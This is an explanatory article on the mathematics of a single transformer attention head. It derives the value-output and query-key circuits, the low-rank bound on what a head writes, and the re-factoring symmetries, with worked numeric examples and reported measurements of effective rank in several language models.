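# How a single attention head writes to the residual stream: a low-rank linear map weighted by softmax attention

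## The residual stream, attention heads and matrix rank

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models, that carries information from one place in a text to another. For each place, the head takes a weighted average of vectors from that place and the places before it, using weights that depend on the text. It transforms this average with matrices that are fixed after training and adds the result to a vector that the model keeps at that place. Because the matrices are narrow, a head can add vectors in only a small share of the directions available to the model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with one stack of layers for the source sentence and another for the translation. GPT-type models have a single stack, which predicts the next piece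 of text from the pieces before it.

### Tokens and the residual stream

Those pieces are tokens, and they are often shorter than words. MIT's *Transformers* (2024), a chapter of course notes, gives the example of "talked", which may split into "talk" and "ed". Each token in a text has a position, numbered from 1 to n. The model looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a learned table. Each embedding has d_model entries, where d_model was 512 in the original transformer and can reach the tens of thousands in large models.

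From then on the model keeps one vector at each position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Write x_i for the stream's vector at position i as it enters a layer. A transformer layer has two parts, an attention layer that runs several heads side by side and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward network), and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the two additions in order:

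x_i(middle) = x_i + the sum of h_i over all heads in the layer

x_i(next) = x_i(middle) + MLP(x_i(middle))

Here h_i is the vector that one head adds at position i. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that current models apply before each part. A model stacks 12 to 96 or more such layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream's vector into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

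At any depth, x_i is the token's embedding plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. A layer cannot overwrite this sum, so it can remove something only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and MLP units do this.

The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention can move information from one position to another. In the original transformer, the MLP multiplies a position's 512 numbers by a matrix to get 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 512. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, and "writes" when it adds a vector to the stream. A head's write is the vector h_i.

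### One attention head, step by step

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers* (2025) starts from the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" refers to the road. A model that works from left to right reaches "it" before the word that shows which noun it refers to, so a useful vector at that position might contain information about both nouns. The embedding of "it" doesn't contain this information, so an attention head has to bring it in from earlier positions.

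Call the position that receives the write the destination, i, and a position that supplies material a source, j. In a causal head, the kind in GPT-type models, the sources are the destination itself and everything before it (j ≤ i). Three learned matrices, each with d_head rows and d_model columns, first shrink the stream's vectors:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

An attention head compares the query q_i, from the destination position, with the key k_j, from a source position. A higher score gives the source's value v_j more weight in what the head moves to the destination. In the original transformer, the head dimension d_head was 64, an eighth of the residual stream's width.

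The comparison itself is a dot product, which the head divides by a constant to give the attention score:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

Vaswani and colleagues explain the constant √d_head by calculating the variance of the scores. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. With 64 dimensions, its typical size is therefore 8, and dividing by √64 reduces it to 1. They suspected that without this scaling, large scores would push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients almost vanish, making training hard.

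The softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum over k ≤ i of exp(s_ik))

Suppose a head at position 3 has the scores 2, 1 and 0 for positions 1, 2 and 3. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, with a total of 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to every score multiplies each exponential and the total by exp(5), which cancels, so the weights depend only on the differences between scores. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 changes the weights to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which concentrates them much more on position 1. An implementation excludes later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.

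With the weights in hand, the head adds up the values and multiplies by a fourth learned matrix, W_O, the output projection, which has d_model rows and d_head columns:

r_i = sum over j ≤ i of A_ij v_j

h_i = W_O r_i

To continue the example, let the values at the three positions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their weighted sum is r_3 = (0.755, 0.335). Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the two columns of W_O are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). The head then writes 0.755 times the first column plus 0.335 times the second, which is (0.755, 0.670, 0.755).

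"Attention Is All You Need" describes the last step differently, stacking the results r_i of all eight heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large matrix. This matrix can be split into eight blocks, each of which multiplies one head's result, so the layer's output is the sum of eight separate writes. Elhage and colleagues prefer the sum because it lets them study each head on its own. The single large multiplication gives the same answer and is faster to compute.

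The table collects the symbols, including two matrix products that are convenient for analysis.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| x_i | residual stream at position i | d_model |
| q_i, k_i, v_i | query, key and value at position i | d_head |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | query, key and value matrices | d_head × d_model |
| W_O | output matrix of one head | d_model × d_head |
| s_ij | attention score of source j for destination i | one number |
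| A | attention pattern, the table of all weights A_ij | n × n |
| h_i | the head's write at position i | d_model |
| W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K | query-key matrix, or QK circuit | d_model × d_model |
| W_OV = W_O W_V | value-output matrix, or OV circuit | d_model × d_model |
| u_j = W_OV x_j | what source j would supply at a weight of 1 | d_model |

Vectors here are columns, as in Elhage et al., and a raised T marks a transpose (rows and columns exchanged). Vaswani et al., Jurafsky and Martin, and Ferrando et al. write vectors as rows, so their formulas have the products in the opposite order, with x W_V W_O instead of W_O W_V x.

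### Linear maps, rank and singular values

A map f from vectors to vectors is linear if f(cx + dy) = c f(x) + d f(y) for all vectors x and y and all numbers c and d. Multiplication by a matrix is linear. For example, the matrix M with rows (0, 0, 3), (0, 0, 4) and (1, 0, 0) sends a vector (x_1, x_2, x_3) to (3x_3, 4x_3, x_1).

The column space of M is the set of all its possible outputs, which are the linear combinations of its columns. The non-zero columns are (0, 0, 1) and (3, 4, 0), so the outputs fill a plane in three-dimensional space. No input produces (1, 0, 0), because the first two coordinates of an output are always in the ratio 3 to 4. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of its column space, so M has rank 2.

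The row space is the set of all linear combinations of the rows. For M, this is the plane of vectors whose second coordinate is zero. The null space contains every input that M sends to zero, here the multiples of (0, 1, 0), so adding any amount of (0, 1, 0) to an input leaves the output unchanged. The null space is perpendicular to the row space, and their dimensions add up to the number of columns, 2 + 1 = 3. When a matrix reads from the residual stream, its output depends only on the part of the input that lies in its row space, while a matrix that writes to the stream can add only vectors in its column space.

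These spaces matter more than individual coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave as before. A single coordinate of a stream vector therefore need not mean anything, though a direction or a plane still can.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of the simplest possible pieces:

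M = σ_1 a_1 b_1ᵀ + σ_2 a_2 b_2ᵀ + ...

Each piece takes the input's component along a unit vector b, multiplies it by the singular value σ ≥ 0, and outputs the result along a unit vector a. The input directions b are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions a. For the example matrix, the first piece multiplies the input's component along (0, 0, 1) by 5 and outputs the result along (0.6, 0.8, 0). The second multiplies the component along (1, 0, 0) by 1 and outputs the result along (0, 0, 1). The third singular value is zero.

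The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. The sizes of those values give further information, because a direction with a gain of 0.001 adds as much to the rank as one with a gain of 5. If the second singular value of M were changed to 0.001, the rank would still be 2, but for most purposes M would behave like a rank-1 matrix.

A bilinear form takes two vectors and returns a number, xᵀBy, that is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. Doubling one vector doubles the number, and doubling both multiplies it by four. The order of the vectors can matter. If B has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), then xᵀBy = x_1 y_2, so x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) give 1, but swapping them gives 0. The dot product of a query and a key is a bilinear form, x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, so a head can score "chicken" highly as a source for "it" without scoring "it" highly as a source for "chicken".

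### Why researchers want a linear description

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights and activations, what computations it performs. Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Linear operations make this work easier, most clearly at the model's output, where the logits are W_U times the final stream vector. Because that vector is a sum, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues use this decomposition to measure how much each component contributes directly to a prediction.

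If one head adds 2 to the logit of "road", another adds 1.5, and everything else subtracts 0.5, the logit is 3. Without the second head's direct term, it would be 1.5. By contrast, an MLP unit that sets negative numbers to zero outputs 1 when it receives 3 from one source and −2 from another. Alone, those inputs would have produced 3 and 0, so there is no obvious way to divide the 1 between them. The division of the logit does not carry over to probabilities, because the final softmax mixes the logits together. It also counts only direct effects. The second head's write feeds every later layer, so removing it could change what those layers add.

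Linear steps also let an analyst trace a connection through the weights without running the model on any text. If one component writes with the matrix W_O and a later one reads with W_V, the product W_V W_O shows which parts of the first component's output the second can read. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. This multiplication works through attention heads but not through MLPs, because their activation function is nonlinear.

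An attention head is only partly linear. Multiplying by W_V, taking the weighted sum and multiplying by W_O are all linear when the weights A_ij are fixed. But the head computes those weights from the same stream vectors, using a bilinear form and a softmax. In a model without layer normalisation, doubling every stream vector would double every value and quadruple every score. The scores 2, 1 and 0 in the earlier example would become 8, 4 and 0, and the weight on position 1 would rise from 0.665 to 0.982. The weighted sum would change from (0.755, 0.335) to about (1.964, 0.037), whereas a linear head would give (1.510, 0.670).

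## The exact formula for what one head writes

For a given attention pattern, a head's effect on the stream reduces to one matrix, W_OV, and one number per pair of positions, A_ij. The derivation follows Elhage and colleagues, who do not claim the mathematics is new. Ferrando and colleagues also credit a 2021 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues for the same rearrangement.

### Splitting the output matrix

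The original transformer's single output matrix gives the same result as a separate matrix for each head, for a simple reason. With H heads, the large matrix has H × d_head columns. Cut it into H blocks of d_head columns each and call them W_O(1) to W_O(H). A matrix times a vector is a sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by the matching entry of the vector. In the stacked vector of results, the entries from head 1 only ever meet the columns in block 1. Therefore

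[W_O(1), W_O(2), ..., W_O(H)] · [r_i(1); r_i(2); ...; r_i(H)] = W_O(1) r_i(1) + W_O(2) r_i(2) + ... + W_O(H) r_i(H)

If two heads with a head dimension of 1 have results 3 and 5, and the output matrix has columns (1, 0) and (2, 1), then multiplying the matrix by the stacked vector (3, 5) gives (13, 5). The first head writes (3, 0) and the second writes (10, 5), which also add up to (13, 5).

The order of the heads doesn't affect this sum, and no head's write depends on another head in the same layer. Two heads can still cancel each other on a particular text. For attention without a causal mask, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) show in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that if no two heads in a layer have the same query-key matrix and their writes sum to zero on every input of every length, then every head's value-output matrix must be zero. The other heads in such a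 layer therefore cannot reproduce a head's write on all inputs, unless that write is always zero. Heads that share a query-key matrix have identical attention patterns, so one head with the sum of their value-output matrices could replace them.

### Merging the value and output matrices

For a single head, put the definitions of r_i and v_j into the write:

h_i = W_O r_i = W_O (sum over j ≤ i of A_ij W_V x_j)

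Multiplication by W_O is linear, so W_O can move inside the sum and past the numbers A_ij:

h_i = sum over j ≤ i of A_ij W_O W_V x_j = sum over j ≤ i of A_ij W_OV x_j

The rank of W_OV is at most d_head. The result is the same whether we multiply each source vector by W_OV and then average, which gives the sum of A_ij u_j, or average the stream vectors first and multiply the average by W_OV once.

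The scores allow the same treatment. Since q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, the head's whole computation is

h_i = sum over j ≤ i of softmax_j(x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head) · W_OV x_j

Queries, keys and values no longer appear in the formula. McCormick (2025) quotes a remark by Elhage and colleagues that these vectors are intermediate results in computing the two low-rank products. Implementations keep the thin matrices because they require less computation. In the original transformer, multiplying a stream vector by a 512 × 512 matrix W_OV would take 262,144 multiplications, whereas multiplying by W_V and then W_O takes 65,536. In a model whose heads are a hundredth as wide as the stream, the merged matrix would take fifty times as many multiplications as the two thin ones.

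In this formula, the destination's vector x_i affects only the weights, and the vector u_j depends only on the source. If two later positions give source j the same weight, they receive the same vector from it. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in one-layer models. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep ... in" and "bay" more likely after "keep ... at". The source "keep" supplies the same vector to both destinations, so the head must also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely. They saw such errors frequently, but thought the head's behavior probably still helped the model overall.

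### A toy head

A head small enough to compute by hand has d_model = 3 and d_head = 1, with these matrices:

W_Q = (0, 0, 1),  W_K = (0, 1, 0),  W_V = (2, 0, 0),  W_O = (0, 0, 1)ᵀ

The query is the third coordinate of the stream, the key is the second, and the value is twice the first. W_O writes the value to the third coordinate. The product W_OV = W_O W_V is therefore a 3 × 3 matrix with a 2 in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere.

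Suppose the residual stream holds x_1 = (1, ln 2, 0), x_2 = (−1, 0, 0) and x_3 = (0, 0, 1), where ln 2 ≈ 0.693. At position 3, the query is 1 and √d_head is 1, so each score equals the key at the source position.

| Source j | Score s_3j | exp(s_3j) | Weight A_3j | Value v_j | u_j = W_OV x_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | (0, 0, 2) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | −2 | (0, 0, −2) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

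The weighted sum of the values is 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and W_O turns it into the write h_3 = (0, 0, 0.5). Averaging the stream vectors first gives (0.25, 0.347, 0.25), which W_OV also maps to (0, 0, 0.5).

At the other two positions the query is zero, so all the scores are zero and the weights are equal. Position 1 has only itself as a source, and the head writes (0, 0, 2) there. At position 2, the two sources each get weight 1/2 and their contributions cancel, so the head writes the zero vector.

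### All positions at once

Let X be the matrix whose columns are x_1 to x_n, and let H_out be the matrix whose columns are the writes h_1 to h_n. The formula for every position together is

H_out = W_OV X Aᵀ

W_OV multiplies X on the left, so it transforms each position's column separately. Multiplying by Aᵀ on the right then mixes the columns, using the same weights for every coordinate of the residual stream.

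Elhage and colleagues write this as a tensor product, A ⊗ W_OV. For matrices, one can read the symbol as an instruction for building a large matrix: replace each entry A_ij of A with the block A_ij W_OV. The large matrix acts on one long vector, made by stacking x_1 to x_n. In this notation, each of the head's three steps acts on one side only and leaves the other side to an identity matrix Id:

- Id ⊗ W_V computes a value at each position.
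- A ⊗ Id mixes the values across positions.
- Id ⊗ W_O maps each result back to the width of the stream.

The rule for multiplying such products is (B ⊗ C)(D ⊗ E) = BD ⊗ CE, provided the sizes match. Applying it twice gives

(Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V) = A ⊗ W_O W_V = A ⊗ W_OV

For the toy head, A has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so A ⊗ W_OV is a 9 × 9 matrix. Only 6 of its 81 entries are non-zero, and they map the first coordinates of the stream vectors to the third coordinates of the writes. When the first coordinates are 1, −1 and 0, the third coordinates of the writes are 2, 0 and 0.5, as before.

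A general linear map between stacks of stream vectors would have far more freedom than a head's map. Most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied had 12 heads of dimension 64, which gives a stream width of 768, and took texts of up to 2,048 tokens. A general map between stacks of that size has about 2.5 trillion entries, while a head's map is determined by the roughly 4.2 million entries of A and the 590,000 of W_OV.

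### The freedom to re-factor W_O and W_V

Only the product W_O W_V appears in the formula, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Let M be any invertible matrix with d_head rows and columns. Replace W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹. Then

(W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O W_V

Every value vector changes from v_j to M v_j, but the head's writes stay the same on every input. In the toy head, M is a single non-zero number. With M = 10, the values become 20, −20 and 0, and W_O becomes (0, 0, 0.1)ᵀ. With M = −1, the values change sign. The write at position 3 is (0, 0, 0.5) in both cases.

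With a larger head dimension, M can also mix coordinates. The example in the previous section had the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted sum (0.755, 0.335) and an output matrix with the columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). Let M have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that the new first coordinate is the sum of the old two. The values become (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the weighted sum becomes (1.090, 0.335), and the second column of W_O becomes (−1, 2, −1). The head still writes (0.755, 0.670, 0.755), but the first coordinate of the value at position 2 changes from 0 to 1. It is therefore a mistake to look for the meaning of a single coordinate, such as "value coordinate 17", in a trained head. MLP units are different because the activation function acts on each unit separately, so a change of coordinates before it generally can't be undone after it.

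The length of a value vector also depends on the choice of coordinates. To show how much a head moves from each position, Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the source's value vector. In the example, the values at positions 1 and 2 both have length 1. After the change of coordinates, their lengths are 1 and 1.41, although the head computes the same function. The vectors u_1 = (1, 0, 1) and u_2 = (0, 2, 0) have lengths 1.41 and 2 in either coordinates, so weighting by the length of u_j avoids the problem. Ferrando and colleagues list both ways of weighting.

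Gradients with respect to the weights are also unreliable for comparing heads, because they depend on how scale is divided between W_V and W_O. If W_V grows tenfold and W_O shrinks tenfold, their product stays the same, but the gradient for W_V becomes ten times smaller and the gradient for W_O ten times larger. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that rescaling queries and keys in this way can change a ranking of heads by gradient size, and calls the value-output case analogous.

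People who merge models by averaging their weights face a related difficulty. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes how re-factoring W_QK and W_OV or reordering heads preserves an attention layer's output. In an extreme case, two heads with the matrices W_V, W_O and −W_V, −W_O do exactly the same thing, but averaging these matrices gives zero.

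Tran and colleagues prove that there is no further freedom under mild conditions. If two attention layers of the same shape give the same output on every input, their weights differ only by an invertible re-factoring of each head's W_QK and W_OV and by the order of the heads. The theorem again concerns attention without a mask. It requires each product to have the highest rank its factors permit, and the query-key matrices of different heads to differ. Tran and colleagues argue that these conditions hold generically, because training starts from random weights. The layer's function therefore determines W_OV, but not W_V and W_O separately. In the original transformer, a head's W_V and W_O together hold 65,536 numbers, and 64² = 4,096 degrees of freedom among them have no effect on what the head computes.

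An analyst who wants definite coordinates can choose a standard factorisation. *transformer lens.FactoredMatrix*, a class in the interpretability library TransformerLens, has a function that does this with the singular value decomposition, giving each factor the square roots of the singular values. Each value coordinate then corresponds to one pair of input and output directions of W_OV. If the non-zero singular values all differ, only the signs remain arbitrary.

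### What is exact and what is approximate

For a given input, h_i = sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j holds exactly. It only regroups the head's multiplications, so the result matches what the head writes, up to rounding error. The formula omits biases and layer normalisation, which require extra terms. It doesn't require the softmax to be nearly linear or attention to be concentrated on one token.

A change of input is another matter, since the weights depend on it. Write A(X) for the pattern that the head computes from X, so that its true output is W_OV X A(X)ᵀ. Now keep the pattern from X and feed in some other input X′:

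F(X′) = W_OV X′ A(X)ᵀ

F is linear in X′ and exactly equals the head's output at X′ = X. For other inputs it is generally an approximation, because the real head would compute a new attention pattern.

Some changes to the input leave the attention pattern unchanged. Suppose the first coordinate of x_1 in the toy head rises from 1 to 3. The queries and keys don't depend on that coordinate, so the weights at position 3 stay at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The value at position 1 becomes 6, and both the real head and F give a write of (0, 0, 2.5). Changing the second coordinate of x_1 would alter the weights, and F would not account for that effect.

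### Running the model twice

Elhage and colleagues extend this idea to a whole model. They imagine running the model on a text, recording every head's attention pattern, and then running it again with each head using its recorded pattern instead of computing one. If the model has only attention layers and no normalisation, the second run consists only of additions and multiplications by fixed matrices, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

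"Linear in the tokens" has a concrete meaning here. Represent the token at position j by a vector t_j as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The embedding is then a matrix product, x_j = W_E t_j. For a model with one attention layer, the second run gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + sum over heads and over j ≤ i of A_ij W_U W_OV W_E t_j

where each head has its own A and W_OV. The first term goes straight from the token's embedding to the prediction. Each remaining term is the contribution of one source token through one head. Suppose a head's recorded weight on "road" is 0.6. Swapping "road" for "street" in the second run changes that head's contribution by 0.6 W_U W_OV W_E (t_street − t_road), regardless of the other words in the text. In an ordinary run, the swap could also change the weights.

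With two layers, the frozen model is a product of two linear maps, one for each layer, placed between the embedding and the unembedding:

(Id + sum over second-layer heads of A₂ ⊗ W_OV,₂) · (Id + sum over first-layer heads of A₁ ⊗ W_OV,₁)

Multiplying this out gives one term for each path that information can take. If each layer has 12 heads, there are 169 terms: 1 that skips all the heads, 24 that pass through a single head, and 144 that pass through one head in each layer. Each of these 144 terms is A₂A₁ ⊗ W_OV,₂ W_OV,₁, which has the same form as one head's map. Elhage and colleagues call such a term a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information forward by two positions.

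Elhage and colleagues also used this thought experiment to measure how much the virtual heads mattered in a two-layer model. They recorded the attention patterns, then ran the model with those patterns fixed, saving each head's output but adding zeros to the stream in its place. Each head therefore read only token embeddings, and the logits came from the direct path alone. In the next run, they added the saved outputs instead of the zeros, which brought in the paths through single heads, and saved the new outputs. Adding those in another run brought in the paths through two heads. The change in loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) between successive runs measured what each kind of path contributed. The virtual heads made little difference in this model, but the researchers suspected that they might matter more in larger ones.

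The second layer depended on the first even though the measured effect was small. A second-layer head computes its scores from a stream that already contains the first layer's writes, so its recorded pattern depends on those writes, and freezing the pattern preserves that dependence. The same model had induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They found the right position using the output of a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. That output affected their attention scores, which the measurement held constant.

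## Why the write is low-rank, and how many dimensions heads use

A head's value-output matrix W_OV has d_model rows and d_model columns, but its rank is at most d_head. For any stream vector x, W_V x is a list of d_head numbers, and W_O turns this list into a combination of its own d_head columns. Such combinations fill a space of at most d_head dimensions, so

rank(W_OV) ≤ d_head

The two sides are equal exactly when the columns of W_O are linearly independent and the rows of W_V are too.

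By the same argument, every write lies in the column space of W_O, since h_i = W_O r_i. The text affects the attention weights and values, but these change only r_i, the list of multipliers for the columns. Training fixes the columns themselves. In the earlier example, the columns of W_O were (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0), so the first and third coordinates of that head's writes are always equal, and no text can make it write (1, 0, 0). Adding a bias b_V to the values keeps the writes in the same space. Because the attention weights sum to one, the bias just adds the constant vector W_O b_V, which is also in the column space.

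GPT-2 small has d_head = 64 and d_model = 768, so each head can write in at most 1/12 of the stream's dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures are 128 and 4,096, which gives 1/32. Dimensions here means independent directions, so a single write in GPT-2 small can still have 768 non-zero coordinates. The same limit applies to reading, because W_V sends at least 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero in GPT-2 small and at least 3,968 of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

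### One write, one matrix and a whole text

In the phrase "low-rank write", "low-rank" describes W_OV, the matrix that produces the write. A single write is just a vector, so the low rank becomes visible across many writes. On a text of 1,000 tokens, one head of GPT-2 small makes 1,000 writes, and together they span at most 64 dimensions.

The map over a whole text, A ⊗ W_OV, takes all n stream vectors at once, and its rank follows a different rule:

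rank(A ⊗ W_OV) = rank(A) × rank(W_OV)

The singular value decomposition shows why. Each input singular direction of A is a pattern over positions, and each input singular direction of W_OV is a direction in the stream. The combined map sends a pair of these to the matching pair of output directions, scaled by the product of the two singular values. The product is non-zero exactly when both singular values are, so the number of non-zero products is rank(A) times rank(W_OV).

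In a causal head, rank(A) is always n. The pattern has zeros above its diagonal, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which is nonzero because the softmax makes each entry positive. The toy head in the previous section has diagonal entries 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so the determinant is 1/8 and the 9 × 9 map has rank 3 × 1 = 3. For a full-rank head of GPT-2 small and 1,000 tokens, the rank is 64,000 out of 768,000, or 1/12.

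Some of those dimensions may contribute very little. For example, an attention pattern with the rows (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01) has rank 2, but its singular values are about 1.41 and 0.007. Without a causal mask, the rank itself can fall. If every position attends to all positions equally, A has rank 1 and the head writes the same vector at every position.

### How many dimensions an attention layer uses

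The bound gives a maximum, and finding out how many dimensions a model uses requires measurement. Exact rank counts even the weakest direction in full, whereas the effective rank gives weak directions less weight. It divides each singular value by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy:

p_k = σ_k / (σ_1 + σ_2 + ...)

effective rank = exp(−sum over k of p_k ln p_k)

For N equal singular values, the result is N. For the values 5 and 1 it is 1.57, and for 5 and 0.001 it is 1.002.

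Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to Llama-3.1-8B in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They ran the model on SlimPajama, a collection of English web pages, code and scientific papers, and recorded 10 million vectors each from the middle layer's attention output, its MLP output and the residual stream after the layer. They subtracted the mean and computed the singular values, each of which is then proportional to the standard deviation along one direction.

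The attention output had an effective rank of about 60% of the stream's width, compared with about 90% for the MLP output and the residual stream. The estimate for the attention output barely varied across five separate samples of 10 million tokens, with a mean of 2,523 dimensions out of 4,096 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

A direction with little variance could still matter to the model's predictions, so the researchers also measured the loss. They projected the vectors at one place onto the strongest singular directions and counted how many directions were needed to undo 99% of the increase in loss caused by setting those vectors to zero. The attention output needed 39.1% of the dimensions, or about 1,600, while the MLP output needed 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%. The baselines differ, since zeroing the whole residual stream presumably raises the loss far more than zeroing one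 attention layer's output. But that would make the standard stricter for attention, because 1% of a smaller increase leaves less room for error, so it doesn't explain why attention needed fewer dimensions.

Results from other models mostly agree, with two exceptions. The table gives effective ranks in the middle layer.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
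| GPT-2 small, SlimPajama | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-160m, SlimPajama | 434 | 594 | 662 |
| Pythia-2.8b, SlimPajama | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, code from GitHub | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, SlimPajama | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |

The attention output has a lower effective rank than the MLP output in every row, but the residual stream has the lowest of the three for Qwen3-8B on code and for Qwen3-4B.

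These figures are all for the sum of a layer's heads. One head of Llama-3.1-8B can fill at most 128 dimensions, so an effective rank of 2,523 requires writes from at least 20 heads. The limit on single heads doesn't explain why the total is only 60%, because the layer's 32 heads could together fill all 4,096 dimensions of the stream (32 × 128).

Wang and colleagues trace part of the shortfall to the output matrix. Let z be the stacked results r_i of all the heads in a layer, and let W_O stand for the layer's full output matrix, so that the layer adds W_O z to the stream. The variance of this output along a unit direction e is

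|W_Oᵀ e|² × (variance of z along the direction of W_Oᵀ e)

The first factor depends only on the weights and measures how strongly W_O writes along e. The second measures how much the heads' results vary in the corresponding direction. When the researchers plotted both factors, the strongest output directions followed the variance of z, while the steep drop among the weakest came mainly from W_O. The heads' results therefore already vary more in some directions than others, and W_O compresses them further. The researchers suggest, as an intuition, that different heads write to overlapping subspaces. The output space has enough dimensions for 32 heads to write to separate subspaces, so any such overlap comes from training.

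The low dimension matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. On attention outputs, many of these directions are never used. With a list of about a million, 87% were unused. Wang and colleagues reduced this to below 1% by starting the directions inside the subspace of greatest variance and changing the optimiser. They consider it unresolved whether low rank causes directions to go unused.

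### Measurements on single heads

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, computed the singular values of the query, key, value and output matrices of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Every matrix had rank 64, so each head's W_OV also has rank 64, the maximum possible. The mean effective rank was fairly close to 64 for each type of matrix, though some heads had noticeably lower values.

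The effective ranks of W_V and W_O are less informative than their exact ranks, because re-factoring W_OV can change the effective ranks. If W_V has only two nonzero singular values, both 1, its effective rank is 2, but scaling up one value coordinate by 100 lowers it to 1.06. Re-factoring doesn't change the spectrum of W_OV.

Weight decay, a common training setting, gives a theoretical reason to expect that spectrum to be uneven. It shrinks all weights a little at every step, which amounts to a penalty on their squares. Each direction of W_OV has a gain σ = ab, where a comes from W_O and b from W_V. For a given σ, the penalty a² + b² is smallest when a = b = √σ, where it equals 2σ. A gain of 0.01 therefore carries a penalty of at least 0.02, whereas a squared penalty on W_OV itself would be only 0.0001. The pressure on weak directions doesn't fade as they shrink, so it can push them to zero.

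Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, report that weight decay as usually applied significantly reduces the rank of both W_OV and W_QK, and that low rank can harm language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a weaker effect. In OLMo-2-1B, the default weight decay left both matrices near full rank, and W_OV stayed close to full rank even at a large weight decay of 1.0. In Llama-2 models, the rank of W_OV was stable up to a weight decay of 1.0, but at higher values it collapsed and performance fell significantly. Ordinary training thus doesn't always leave W_OV with a rank far below d_head.

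Even a full-rank matrix may produce outputs that vary in only a few directions, if its inputs do. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, measured queries, keys and values in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ_1² + σ_2² + ...) / σ_1², where σ_1 is the largest singular value

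They put the stable rank of the values at about 0.5% of the maximum possible rank, and that of the queries and keys at about 0.1%. These percentages can't refer to single heads with a dimension of 128, because a stable rank is never below 1, which is already 0.8% of 128. They must describe projections for several heads together.

They also don't contradict the 60% for attention outputs, since the two measures can differ widely on the same data. Take 128 singular values, one equal to 10 and the rest equal to 1. The stable rank is 227/100 = 2.27, while the effective rank is about 116. A low stable rank means that one direction dominates, but the others may still be needed. The training method that Ramasinghe and colleagues built on this observation gives better evidence on whether they are. It confines keys and values to small subspaces that vary with the text. This cut the communication between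 computers by more than 95%, and models of up to a billion parameters learned as well as before.

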